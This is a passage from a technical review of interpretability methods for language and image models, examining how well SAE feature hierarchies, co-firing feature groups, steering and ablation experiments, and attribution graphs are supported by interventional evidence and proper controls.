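To test real SAEs, the researchers took families of nouns from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They measured how closely the decoder directions in a Pythia-160M SAE matched each family's shared direction compared with its children's directions. Families with a higher predicted threshold should favour the parent less. In held-out families, after controlling for family size, the correlation between predicted threshold and preference for the parent was −0.61 at layer 6 and −0.91 at layer 11. Families with randomly substituted children did not reproduce these correlations.

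These correlations are strong, but with family size held fixed, the predicted threshold varies almost entirely with $\alpha^2$. They therefore show mainly that families with more distinct members have more distinct directions in the dictionary, which could be true even if this theory were wrong. Zhang and colleagues also developed the measure after their preregistered test failed. That test used the share of a family's members with the same most active feature, and it gave a correlation of +0.41, while the theory required −0.6 or lower.

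In an intervention at layer 6, adding a family's parent direction raised the score for the parent category by a median of 0.0523 logits relative to alternatives. Adding a child direction raised it by the same amount, while random directions had almost no effect. The directions influence the model's output in the expected way, but the experiment doesn't distinguish the effect of a parent direction from that of a child direction. A better test would separate the shared direction from the child-specific one and measure the score for the child category as well as the parent category.

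### Interventions that separate general from specific

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, come closer to such a test, using groups of MLP neurons instead of SAE features. They factorised neuron activations to find groups of neurons that fire together. The groups for the seven days of the week share a core of neurons, and each day also has its own exclusive neurons. They then prompted GPT-2 Large with "I think that" and separately amplified the core neurons and each day's exclusive neurons.

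Amplifying the shared core raised the scores of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0 logits. Amplifying one day's exclusive neurons raised that day by 0.5 to 4.5 logits and usually lowered the others. For instance, amplifying Sunday's neurons raised "Sunday" by 2.6 and lowered every other day by 0.4 to 2.0. Co-activation had identified the groups, and the intervention confirmed that the shared and exclusive parts have different effects. The main limitations are that the test used one short prompt and that amplifying neurons doesn't show what the model normally depends on them for. The results table also has no comparison with random groups of neurons.

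| Study | Evidence for the hierarchy | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| *Tree SAE* | Coverage and alignment with a probe | None on parent-child pairs |
| Grandien and colleagues | Co-activation and image similarity | None |
| Shen and colleagues | Co-activation, reconstruction and labels | Adds and ablates single features, not linked pairs |
| Zhang and colleagues | Decoder directions | Adds parent and child directions, with equal effects |
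| Chanin and colleagues | A probe for a known concept | Ablates the child and finds that it carries the parent's property |
| Shafran and colleagues | Shared neurons | Amplifies shared and exclusive neurons separately |

### What ablating a parent should do

A decisive test would measure a general outcome and a specific one on prompts where both features fire. For a weekday feature and its Monday child, the general outcome could be the average score of all seven days minus that of comparable words such as months. The specific outcome could be the score of "Monday" minus the average of the other six days. Suppose these are 6 and 4 without any intervention. The possible explanations then predict different results:

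| Explanation | Ablate the parent | Ablate the child |
|---|---|---|
| The parent supplies the general property and the child supplies the detail. | General 0, specific 4 | General 6, specific 0 |
| The model uses the child only in combination with the parent. | General 0, specific 0 | General 6, specific 0 |
| The child has absorbed the parent. | General 6, specific 4 | General 0, specific 0 |
| The supposed parent is unrelated. | General 6, specific 4 | General 6, specific 0 |

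For absorption, the parent is silent on these prompts or fires too weakly to matter. Real results would be less clean, so it helps to calculate how much the child's effect depends on the parent. Let $Y(p,c)$ be the specific outcome, with 1 for a feature left alone and 0 for one ablated. The dependence is

$$D=\big[Y(1,1)-Y(1,0)\big]-\big[Y(0,1)-Y(0,0)\big].$$

The first bracket is the child's effect with the parent present, and the second is its effect with the parent ablated. If $D$ is near zero, parent and child contribute separately. This would still support a hierarchy of general and specific contributions if two conditions hold. Ablating the parent must also remove the general property for the other days, and it must have little effect on features outside the family. If $D$ is close to the child's full effect, the child acts through the parent.

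The test needs a matched control because transformers rescale the residual stream before each attention and MLP block. Removing any large vector therefore changes the effect of what remains, so $D$ could differ from zero even for an unrelated feature. A suitable control is a feature that fires on the same prompts at a similar strength but isn't a supposed parent. It also helps to split the child's direction into the part along the parent and the remainder, then ablate each separately, because soft absorption could otherwise make a real parent look unimportant.

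None of the studies above ran this full comparison on SAE parents and children. When a child has several parents, as the appellant feature does, the comparison would also have to include ablating them together, because ablating one redundant parent can have little effect while the others remain active.

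## Do features that fire together work together as a module?

Ablating several parents at once is one way to intervene on a whole set of features. Claims about modules depend on such interventions, because a set of features is a module only if it works as a unit. It is not enough that its members fire together or that each affects the same behaviour. The strongest evidence that co-firing can identify modules comes from Deng and colleagues, who assembled the China and capital-city groups.

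### Groups from a single prompt

They gave Gemma 2 2B three kinds of question: facts about ten countries (capital, currency and language), translations of eleven English words into three languages, and five transformations of eight verbs, such as past tense and antonym. In each question they distinguish a *concept*, such as China, from a *relation*, such as "capital city of". Their method runs as follows:

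1. Give the model a prompt with three worked examples and record the SAE activations in every layer.
2. In each layer, keep the features that are among the five most active on at least one token.
3. Link two features in adjacent layers if the Pearson correlation of their activations across the prompt exceeds 0.9.
4. Discard features that fire on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus, and then any feature with no links.
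5. Treat each connected set of remaining features as a group.
6. Ablate each group and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

Usually only two or three groups per prompt had a large effect, and the researchers chose among these by hand. For country facts, they picked groups whose removal changed the answer in an understandable way, such as from Beijing to other capitals. For the other tasks, no single group was enough, so they merged several influential ones.

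The correlations in step 3 are weaker evidence than the threshold of 0.9 suggests. The prompt about China's capital has about 32 tokens, only one of which is "China". Any two features that fire only on that token have a correlation of exactly 1, whether or not one affects the other. A link in the China group may therefore mean only that both features respond to the word "China". The group also spans nearly every layer, so many of its members could be the same signal carried forward by the residual stream.

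### From China to Nigeria

For the steering test, Deng and colleagues reworded the questions and left out the worked examples. In the swap from China to Nigeria described earlier, they raised each feature in the Nigeria group by a fixed fraction of its recorded maximum. The model then gave "Abuja" a probability of 87%. The same swap changed the model's answer for the currency to the naira (75%) and for the main language to English (71%), with Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo among the next most likely answers.

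Replacing the capital-city group with the language group kept the country and changed the question, so the top answers became "Mandarin" (35%) and "Chinese" (28%). When the researchers swapped both groups at once, the model answered the question about China's capital with Nigeria's language, English (75%). The average success rates were:

| Questions | Changing the concept | Changing the relation | Changing both |
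|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformations | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The country results were similar in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 93%, 97% and 92%.

These are best-case rates, because the researchers tried 20 steering strengths on these questions and reported the rate for the best one. Swapping countries worked in 96% of cases at a strength of 0.10, but in 54% at 0.20 and 22% at 0.25. The scoring was also lenient, since an answer counted if it contained an acceptable word anywhere in its first five tokens. A few successes were automatic because France, Germany and Spain share a currency, and Nigeria, the UK and the US share a language on the researchers' list, but this affects only 12 of the 270 country swaps.

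The averages for verbs combine very different results. Changing the relation worked in 81% of cases when the target was the verb's first letter and 31% when it was capitalisation, but never for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense. Most of the failed outputs were unintelligible. Deng and colleagues suggest that their groups work by promoting a certain kind of token, such as currencies or Spanish words. Promoting a fixed set of tokens can't produce the right antonym for every verb, because the answer depends on the verb. Some groups also represent something other than their label. Steering towards "sink" in past-tense questions produced "sought" and "slid", so that group may represent words beginning with s.

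### How much the group adds

The researchers selected groups partly by their ablation effects, so finding that ablation changes the answer is not independent evidence. The steering results are better evidence because the selection did not guarantee that amplifying the Nigeria group would produce Nigeria's capital, currency and language when the question was worded differently. The group evidently carries information about the country in a form that later layers can use.

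It is less clear whether this takes a group of features. Deng and colleagues repeated the country experiment using only the feature whose ablation had the largest effect for each concept and relation. Success fell from 96% to 83% for concepts, from 93% to 83% for relations, and from 90% to 75% for both together. The rest of the group therefore added 10 to 15 percentage points. This gap may overstate the group's contribution, because the paper doesn't mention retuning the steering strength for single features, and a strength that suits dozens of features could be too weak for one.

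Neither the paper nor its appendices include a comparison with random groups of the same size. This is a minor gap for steering, since random features would hardly ever produce "Abuja". A more demanding control would use the same number of features from the same layers that fire on the word "Nigeria", chosen without regard to their correlations. If those features worked just as well, the correlation step would have contributed nothing. The groups that the researchers passed over are a different, partial control. Their members also fired together, but ablating them had little effect, so firing together is not enough to make a group important.

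Size-matched groups would help more in testing specificity. The researchers ablated groups from one task and measured accuracy on all three tasks, excluding questions about the ablated items. Without ablation, the model answered every question correctly.

| Source of the ablated groups | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
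| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb transformations | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The country groups are quite specific, but the verb groups are not, since ablating them made the model fail on more than a quarter of the questions about countries. Ablating random groups of the same size and activity would show whether that damage is due to the verb features in particular.

The interventions also replaced the model's activations with SAE reconstructions, which omit the reconstruction error. Omitting the error can't have hurt the country answers much by itself, because they stayed at 100% when the researchers ablated translation groups. But it could make a group look more necessary than it is, if the error normally contains the same information as the group. A follow-up with transcoders suggests that this is a real possibility. On some prompts, the researchers could ablate essentially all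 the most active transcoder features without changing the answer, which they attribute partly to information in the error term. Steering with transcoder groups succeeded only 27% of the time.

### Interaction between two features

If a group works as a unit, its members should depend on one another in some way. The simplest case has two features, A and B, that both support an answer. Let $Y$ be the score for that answer with the listed features present. Their *interaction* is

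$$I = Y(A,B)-Y(A)-Y(B)+Y(\text{neither}).$$

Three different networks could give the same score of 2 when both features are present:

| How the features combine | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes separately | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Both are needed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

In all three networks, ablating both features lowers the score by 2. Ablating only one lowers it by 1 if the features contribute separately, by 2 if both are needed, and by nothing if either is enough. So the joint ablation lowers the score by less than the sum of the single ablations when features cooperate, and by more when they can replace each other.

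If a gate needs three features at once, the joint effect of ablating them would be one third of the sum of their individual effects. The joint effects in the Geneformer ablations described earlier were smaller than the sums, so they don't support Kendiukhov's conclusion that the model has no gates that require several features at once. The ratio of joint effect to sum was also about the same for the one set that mixed two biological pathways as for sets from a single pathway, so it gives no sign that a pathway is a module.

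Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, give an example of the opposite pattern in attention heads rather than SAE features. In GPT-2 small, three heads help write the correct name in the indirect-object task, and eight others act as backups. Ablating the three lowers the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28 logits, from 2.57. Ablating all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

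To find the backups, the researchers ablated every other head twice, once with the three main heads in place and once with them removed, and ranked the heads by how much their effect grew. A true backup outranked a non-backup head 94% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then repeated the test with 16 other sets of three heads that did similar damage, changed the output by a similar amount and lay at similar depths. The figure was only about 40%. The backups therefore become more important specifically when the three main heads are removed, not after any comparable damage. The same design would work for features, and it needs only two ablation runs per candidate, plus two shared baselines, instead of one for every possible subset.

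The choice of scale can make independent features appear to interact. Deng and colleagues measured the effects of their ablations by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in logits. If ten features each shift the logits by the same amount in the same direction, and ablating one gives a divergence of 0.001, ablating all ten would give about 0.1. This is ten times the sum of their separate effects, even though the features act independently.

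### How often single effects add up

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured interactions among features that are active at the same time. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer and token. They removed random subsets of these features, kept everything else fixed (including the reconstruction error), and recorded a score such as the logit of the correct answer. They fitted two formulas to the scores from 256 subsets. The first adds up a fixed effect for each feature, and the second also includes an interaction for each of the 120 pairs. They tested both formulas on 128 new subsets.

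Across six tasks in Gemma 3 4B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the simple sum of single effects typically left only 1.5% to 8.2% of the variation in the score unexplained. Adding pairwise effects still improved the ranking of subsets in all 18 combinations of model and task, raising the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996. Interactions were usually larger in early layers, partly because an early edit passes through more of the network. In those layers, the simple sum left 11% to 28% of the variation unexplained on three of the tasks.

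These percentages can make interactions look weaker than they are. If two features form an AND gate and each is present in a random half of the subsets, their separate effects leave only a third of the variation unexplained, because the presence of either one makes the full score more likely. A strong feature can also make a small module hard to detect. If one feature contributes 10 points by itself and two others contribute 1 point only when both are present, the interaction accounts for about 0.25% of the variation. The results show that most of the variation comes from features acting separately, but they don't rule out small groups of features that work together.

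Ma and colleagues also tested whether any 16 directions would have behaved this way. They mixed the features' contributions into 16 new ones with the same total and repeated the measurement. The mixtures interacted more than the original features in all 18 comparisons. In Mistral, the unexplained share rose from 2.2% to 12.0% for subject–verb agreement but barely changed for number comparison. Learned features are therefore comparatively independent, which supports studying them one at a time. The result also counts against treating every set of features that fires together as a module, because the 16 features in each test were all active on the same token and their effects still mostly added up.

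Steering gave a different result. Ma and colleagues took 16 features, each from a different layer of Llama 3.1 8B, that earlier work had chosen because their activations correlated with correct answers. They steered with 1,024 combinations of these features and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. The sum of the features' individual effects left 64% of the variation in accuracy unexplained, and adding pair effects reduced this to 39%. In 5 of the 14 subjects, however, adding pair effects made predictions on new combinations worse.

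Several differences could explain why effects added up so poorly here. Accuracy changes only when an answer flips, so two edits that are each too weak to flip an answer can flip it together. The features also lay in different layers, so an early edit could change how the model responded to a later one. Whatever the cause, anyone steering with a group of features across many layers, as Deng and colleagues did, can't safely predict the result from the features' separate effects.

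### Controls that match the set

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* reports the best-controlled ablation of a co-firing set. It uses tasks that Gemma 2 2B must solve from information in the prompt, such as repeating the word that followed an earlier random sequence. For each task, the researchers selected the layer 12 features that were active just before the answer on at least 90% of examples, and consistently so across prompt formats or contexts. They chose the features by firing alone, without looking at ablation effects.

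They then ablated each selected set at the final token, kept the reconstruction error, and compared the result with 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly their features fire. The results for a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest activations, were:

| Task | Features in the set | Accuracy after ablating the set | Accuracy after ablating matched sets |
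|---|---|---|---|
| Copying after a repeated sequence | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Matching trigger words to a label | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Completing rules about invented categories | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating words | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Accuracy started at 100% because the test included only examples the model had answered correctly. The selected sets did more damage than their controls in all twelve combinations of task and SAE type. The matching can't be perfect. The selection had already taken every feature that met the firing thresholds, so the controls must fire somewhat less consistently on the task. But a small difference in frequency is unlikely to explain a gap of 75 percentage points.

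The effect depended on the dictionary. With a standard ReLU SAE on the same layer, ablating 25 features for the trigger-word task left accuracy at 76.5%. An auditor using that dictionary would have concluded that the selected features mattered much less.

The experiment shows that researchers can use firing patterns to find a set of features that a task depends on. It doesn't show that the features work together, because one or two of the nine trigger-word features might account for the whole drop. The paper states that the result doesn't make every feature necessary. In the TopK SAE, the copying and trigger-word sets also shared 40% of their combined members, so neither set is specific to one task. The comparison also doesn't show whether ablating a set spares unrelated abilities. Deng and colleagues did measure this, but without matched controls.

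Another part of the study helps explain why the verb groups were so hard to steer with. The researchers ablated the selected features one at a time in many contexts and checked whether the output shifted in a similar direction each time. Of the 80 features with a classifiable pattern, 74 had effects that were scattered or spread over many directions, and only 3 had one consistent direction. A feature that helps with copying, for example, has to promote "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. A feature can therefore be essential to an operation even if amplifying it produces no predictable answer, so failed steering is weak evidence against a module of this kind.

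### Evidence beyond the sum of single effects

If 60 features that fire together form a China module, ablating all of them should disrupt answers about China on new prompts, leave other answers intact, and do more damage than ablating matched sets of features. The matched features should lie in the same layers, fire as often and as strongly, and fire on the same tokens. Without matching the tokens, the test will only show that the word "China" matters to a question about China. A further comparison would ablate the 60 features with the largest individual effects. If that works as well, grouping features by co-firing has added nothing beyond measuring their effects one at a time.

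A group can pass all these tests even if its features act independently. The next step is to compare the group's joint effect with the sum of its features' individual effects, measured in logits so that independent effects can add up. If the two are equal, the group is a list of features that shift the output in the same direction. Such a list can be useful for steering, but calling it a module implies that its features depend on one another, which the evidence doesn't support.

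If ablating features together has a different effect from the sum of their separate effects, the difference needs a control, because later layers are nonlinear and any two large edits may interact. To count as a module, the group must have stronger interactions among its members than between its members and equally influential features outside it. Testing every pair among 60 features would take 1,770 joint ablations per prompt. Splitting the group randomly into halves requires fewer ablations. The interaction between the halves can then be compared with the interaction between one half and a matched set of features from outside the group.

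Joint ablation tests can mislead when a group spans many layers, because one signal can pass through those layers unchanged. If ten features in ten successive layers all represent one signal that contributes 2 logits, ablating any one of them removes the signal from the residual stream. Each single ablation therefore removes 2 logits, and so does ablating all ten together. The single effects sum to 20 logits, compared with a joint effect of 2, so the features appear to depend on each other completely even though they all represent the same information. Restricting the test to features in a single layer avoids this problem.

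The method of Ma and colleagues estimates an interaction for every pair of features within a single layer. It could be used to test directly whether modules can be found from co-occurrence, by checking whether pairs that often fire together across a large corpus have larger interactions than other pairs.

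## How well do feature circuits predict the effects of interventions?

A feature circuit makes more precise claims than a module because it specifies which features influence which others, and often by how much. Researchers usually infer these influences from gradients or weights, which can distinguish a fork (one feature influences two others) from a chain (each feature influences the next) when co-occurrence can't. Each inferred influence is still only a prediction about what an intervention would do. Many circuits also describe a substitute model that may work differently from the original.

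### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues built circuits from SAE features in Pythia 70M, mainly for subject–verb agreement. In one task, the input is "The athlete that the managers like" and the model must give "does" a higher probability than "do". They treated each feature and reconstruction error as a node, and used attribution to estimate how patching each node would change the relative probability of the two verbs. Because these effects can be nonlinear, they took gradients at ten points between a node's original value and its patched value. They kept the nodes with large estimated effects, then selected the links between them in a similar way.

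They tested the resulting circuits with real ablations on new prompts. Let $m(C)$ be the model's average preference for the correct verb when every node outside circuit $C$ has its average value. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node at its average. If the full model scores 5, the fully ablated model 1 and the circuit 3, faithfulness is 0.5. To test *completeness*, they ablated the circuit and kept everything else. If the circuit contains everything that matters, the faithfulness of the remainder should be near zero.

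Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. This comparison overstates the features' advantage, because a single error node can carry a vector of unexplained information, and removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The completeness results were stronger, because ablating a few of the circuit's features eliminated the model's ability to do the task even with every error node in place.

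*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that the circuits Marks and colleagues actually interpreted are smaller and much less faithful. For agreement across a relative clause, they raised the threshold until the circuit had 86 nodes, few enough to label by hand. Its faithfulness was 0.21, so their explanation covers about a fifth of the model's performance on this task.

Both tests also evaluate only the choice of nodes. They keep all connections among the remaining nodes, so a circuit with the right features would get the same score even if its arrows were wrong.

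### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues draw a circuit for a single prompt, which they call an attribution graph. The steps are:

1. Build the substitute model described earlier, with a cross-layer transcoder in place of the MLPs and with attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their values on the prompt.
2. At each layer and token, add an error term equal to the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's reconstruction.
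3. Create a node for each active feature at each token, each input token, each error term and each likely output.
4. Compute the edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ as $A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$, the source's activation times an effective weight.
5. Remove the nodes and edges that contribute least to the output.

The effective weight adds up every route from what the source writes to what the target reads, through the residual stream and the attention heads. Take the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer test model completes with "DAG". Its graph links features for "Digital" to features at the end of the prompt that promote words starting with D. To make up some numbers, suppose a "Digital" feature has an activation of 5 and only one attention head connects it to the target. The head gives "Digital" 40% of its attention, and after the head's transformation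 the feature's direction has a dot product of 2 with the target's encoder direction. Then

$$w=0.4\times2=0.8,\qquad A=5\times0.8=4.$$

If the "Digital" feature contributes 4 to the target's input and the other inputs add up to 3, the total is 7. Ablating "Digital" should reduce the total to 3, and if the target fires only above 6, it should stop firing.

Ameisen and colleagues compute an *influence* score for routes that pass through several features. They take the absolute value of every edge, scale the edges entering each node so that they sum to 1, multiply the edges along each path and add up the products. In the example, the "Digital" feature supplies 4/7 of the target's input. If the target supplies a fifth of the input to "DAG", this path contributes about 0.11. Influence ignores signs, so a feature that suppresses the answer can score as highly as one that supports it.

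The error terms guarantee that the substitute produces exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. Even a transcoder that always output zero would match, because the error terms would make up the difference, so the match is not evidence that the two work alike. The 50% agreement mentioned earlier is for the substitute without error terms. Ameisen and colleagues measured it on deliberately hard prompts, keeping only those where the model was right but less than 80% confident. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model on prompts from its own tasks, so agreement may depend heavily on the prompts.

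### Weights that apply to every prompt

An attribution graph covers one prompt. To find connections that hold across prompts, one can leave out the activations and use only the weights. The direct connection from $s$ to $t$ is

$$V_{st}=\Big\langle \sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t} d_s^{\ell},\; e_t\Big\rangle,$$

where $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector that the source writes at layer $\ell$ and $e_t$ is the target's encoder direction. Researchers call $V_{st}$ a *virtual weight*.

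Many large virtual weights are meaningless. Feature directions overlap in the residual stream, so almost every pair of features has some connection. Ameisen and colleagues call the meaningless connections *interference*. Even among positive weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that never fired together in about 150 million tokens.

They therefore reweight the connections by co-activation. With $i$ as the source and $j$ as the target, the *expected residual attribution* (ERA) and its target-weighted version (TWERA) are

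$$V^{\mathrm{ERA}}_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j>0)\,a_i\big]\,V_{ij},\qquad V^{\mathrm{TWERA}}_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_ja_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\,V_{ij}.$$

The fraction in TWERA is the source's average activation, with more weight on the tokens where the target fires strongly. Four invented connections illustrate its effect:

| Connection | Virtual weight | Weighted average of source activation | TWERA |
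|---|---|---|---|
| Large weight, features never fire together | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate weight, features sometimes fire together | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tiny weight, features almost always fire together | 0.02 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Source always silences the target | −3 | 0 | 0 |

Reweighting removes the interference in the top row, and in practice it made the strongest connections much easier to interpret. But it also ranks the tiny weight above the moderate one. Ameisen and colleagues often saw this kind of reordering and concluded that TWERA relies heavily on co-activation. This brings back the problem of common causes, because an earlier signal that drives both features will inflate any slight connection between them. TWERA also hides successful suppression, as in the bottom row, and omits connections that run through attention.

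A follow-up from Anthropic measured interference directly. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, expanded a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. They scored each weight in two ways. A weight's *effectiveness* is an estimate of how much it changes the output probabilities:

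$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big].$$

Here $a$ lists the weight's contributions to the scores of all possible next tokens, and $p$ gives those tokens' probabilities. A weight that affects only implausible tokens scores near zero. A weight's *helpfulness* is the average increase in the model's prediction loss when the researchers ablate it. Helpfulness is interventional evidence about a single connection, although the ablation doesn't correspond to any edit to the original parameters.

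The token "IN" in "ACETYLCHOLINE" is one example. Its largest direct weight promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the weight can only make predictions worse. Ranking weights by effectiveness moved this one far down the list and raised the correct continuation, "E", to second place. But for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights already promoted sensible continuations.

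Almost all the weights ranked most effective were helpful, but in the middle of the ranking helpful and harmful weights were mixed together. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, from roughly 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. The remaining model is still too large to read. Even the 2.4% of weights that supply 90% of the total helpfulness would number about 8 million, nearly three times the original model's parameter count. Turner and colleagues describe ERA and TWERA as proxies for effectiveness that take less compute, and found that the metrics behave similarly. This supports using co-activation as a filter in one tiny model, though they also found a feature for line breaks in code whose most effective inputs were inhibitory.

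### Predicted and measured effects

Ameisen and colleagues checked their graphs by ablating every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measuring how later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between influence in the graph and the size of the measured effect was 0.72. Few pairs of features had high influence and no effect, or the reverse.

Part of this agreement is automatic because the researchers held attention fixed during the ablations, as it is in the graph. They acknowledge that direct edges are then "nearly forced to be confirmed". The informative cases are indirect effects, where ablating A should weaken B and thereby C. In a broader test, they perturbed both the original model and the substitute and compared the responses, which had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later. The mismatch grew with every layer, and larger dictionaries were slightly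 worse. Predictions about long chains therefore deserve less trust than those about the next few layers.

In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) ran a similar test on FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator with separate streams for text and image. In each of 86 graphs, they ablated the 30 most influential features one at a time and measured the others. The rest of the model ran normally, so attention could change. The average rank correlation was 0.68 for graphs that explain an image feature and 0.55 for those that explain a text feature, but individual graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90. The graphs came from the paper's own case studies, so they aren't a random sample.

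Neither test shows how well co-activation would have ranked the same pairs. The closest comparison is another experiment by Mazur and colleagues. The generator tends to draw stop signs, ladybirds and pomegranates in red even when the prompt asks for another colour. The researchers suppressed a feature for red together with three companions, which they chose either from the graph or by co-activation with the red feature. An annotator who didn't know which method had produced an image judged eight prompts with 30 images each:

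| Features suppressed | Requested colour appeared | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red feature only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Red feature and three chosen by co-activation | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Red feature and three chosen from the graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

In FLUX.1[schnell], the graph's advantage in colour was not statistically significant. The graph destroyed fewer objects, and 30 of its roughly 33 failures came from a single prompt, for a blue strawberry. Because failures cluster by prompt, the comparison is less certain than 240 images would suggest. The graph's advantage in colour was larger in two other image generators, at 82% against 63% and 66% against 41%, though an AI model was the only judge. Co-activation was therefore competitive with the graph for controlling one feature's effects in FLUX.1[schnell], but did less well in the other two generators.

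### What the graphs leave out

The best-known gap is that attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they don't explain why the model attended to a particular word. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Sally", and the graph traces this answer to the earlier word "Sally". For a multiple-choice question, the graph similarly traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options. Ameisen and colleagues say that this limitation makes many graphs essentially useless.

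Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly fill the gap. Before normalisation, the attention that one token pays to another is a product of their activation vectors, so it splits into contributions from pairs of features:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i,j}a_i\,a_j\;d_i^\top W_{QK}\,d_j+\text{bias and error terms}.$$

Feature $i$ is active on the token that attends, feature $j$ is active on the token that receives attention, and $W_{QK}$ belongs to the attention head. In the "Sally" example, features for names of aunts and uncles contributed strongly to the scores of the relevant heads. When the researchers removed these contributions, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice example, moving "correct answer" features from one option to another changed the model's choice. But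 to make this improvement, Kamath and colleagues use SAEs on the residual stream, so the edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only near the original prompt. Because of error nodes, they also could not see how the model had identified the correct answer.

Graphs also show only active features by default, although inactive features can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for known people and things suppress a "can't answer" feature. To explain a confident wrong answer, a researcher needs to know why that feature was inactive, but the graph omits it. Ameisen and colleagues found the feature by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

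When a suppressing feature is active, a graph can reveal it through negative edges. In FLUX.1[schnell], Mazur and colleagues found a feature that fires on the word "dog" and inhibits cat features. Reversing this feature on prompts for dogs produced no cats in 36 attempts, suppressing the dog features produced one, and doing both at lower strengths produced 13.

The unexplained error can be large. For image features in that model, earlier features accounted for only 46% of the quantity that the graph explains and error nodes for 30%, compared with 84% and about 4% for text features. In another example, a language model refused a request, written with scrambled spelling, for password-stealing software. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what had triggered the refusal. An auditor is likely to care about unusual inputs of this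 kind, which the transcoder represents poorly because they differ from its training data.

Even an accurate transcoder may compute its output differently from the MLP. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 public transcoders and found that many features closely match a single neuron in the original MLP. These neuron-like features accounted for over half of all feature activations in the late layers of most models. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 94% of them had a close match in another training run, compared with about 9% of the other features.

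The remaining features also failed to match the MLP's slopes, which measure how its output responds to small changes in its input. This matters for circuits because a path through a transcoder feature predicts what happens when that feature's input changes. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that keeping only the most active neurons, with a trained linear correction, preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did but reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Transcoders were much better at representing specific two-word phrases.

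### Grouping the nodes

A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers merge similar features by hand into *supernodes*. Some grouping is necessary. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", no single feature was active on all twelve. But manual grouping lets researchers choose sets that fit a preferred explanation, and Ameisen and colleagues found no automatic method that produced all the groupings they needed.

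*Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) replaces the manual step with fixed rules. The method tests each feature on four or five short prompts about the concepts in the original prompt, and the rules label the feature by where it fires. For example, a feature that always peaks on "Texas" goes in the Texas group, and one that peaks just before "Austin" goes in a group for saying "Austin".

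The groups were tested in Gemma 2 2B by suppressing those for one entity, amplifying those for another, and checking whether the answer changed to match the second entity. Attention was allowed to change during the intervention. One set of controls used random features from the same layers, and another used the most influential nodes in the graph, matched to the labelled groups in total influence.

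| Question | Labelled groups | Equally influential nodes | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| Author of a character's book | 77.8% | 4.4% | 0.0% |
| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 7.1% | 1.1% |

Influence alone was a poor basis for choosing features, probably because many influential nodes have the same function for every state or book. The labels came from observing when features fire on a few well-chosen prompts, so observational evidence added a great deal once the graph had narrowed the candidates. The automatic groups also did about as well as the human ones when the target was Austin, succeeding for 40 of 49 source states, compared with 38 for the human groups.

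These are best-case rates, because the researchers counted a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked, and they searched for a suitable strength when the default failed. They ran a similar search over strengths for the controls, so the gap is still convincing. But a successful swap doesn't confirm the graph's route from city to state to capital, because many swaps amplified features that promote the new answer directly.

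### Graphs as hypotheses

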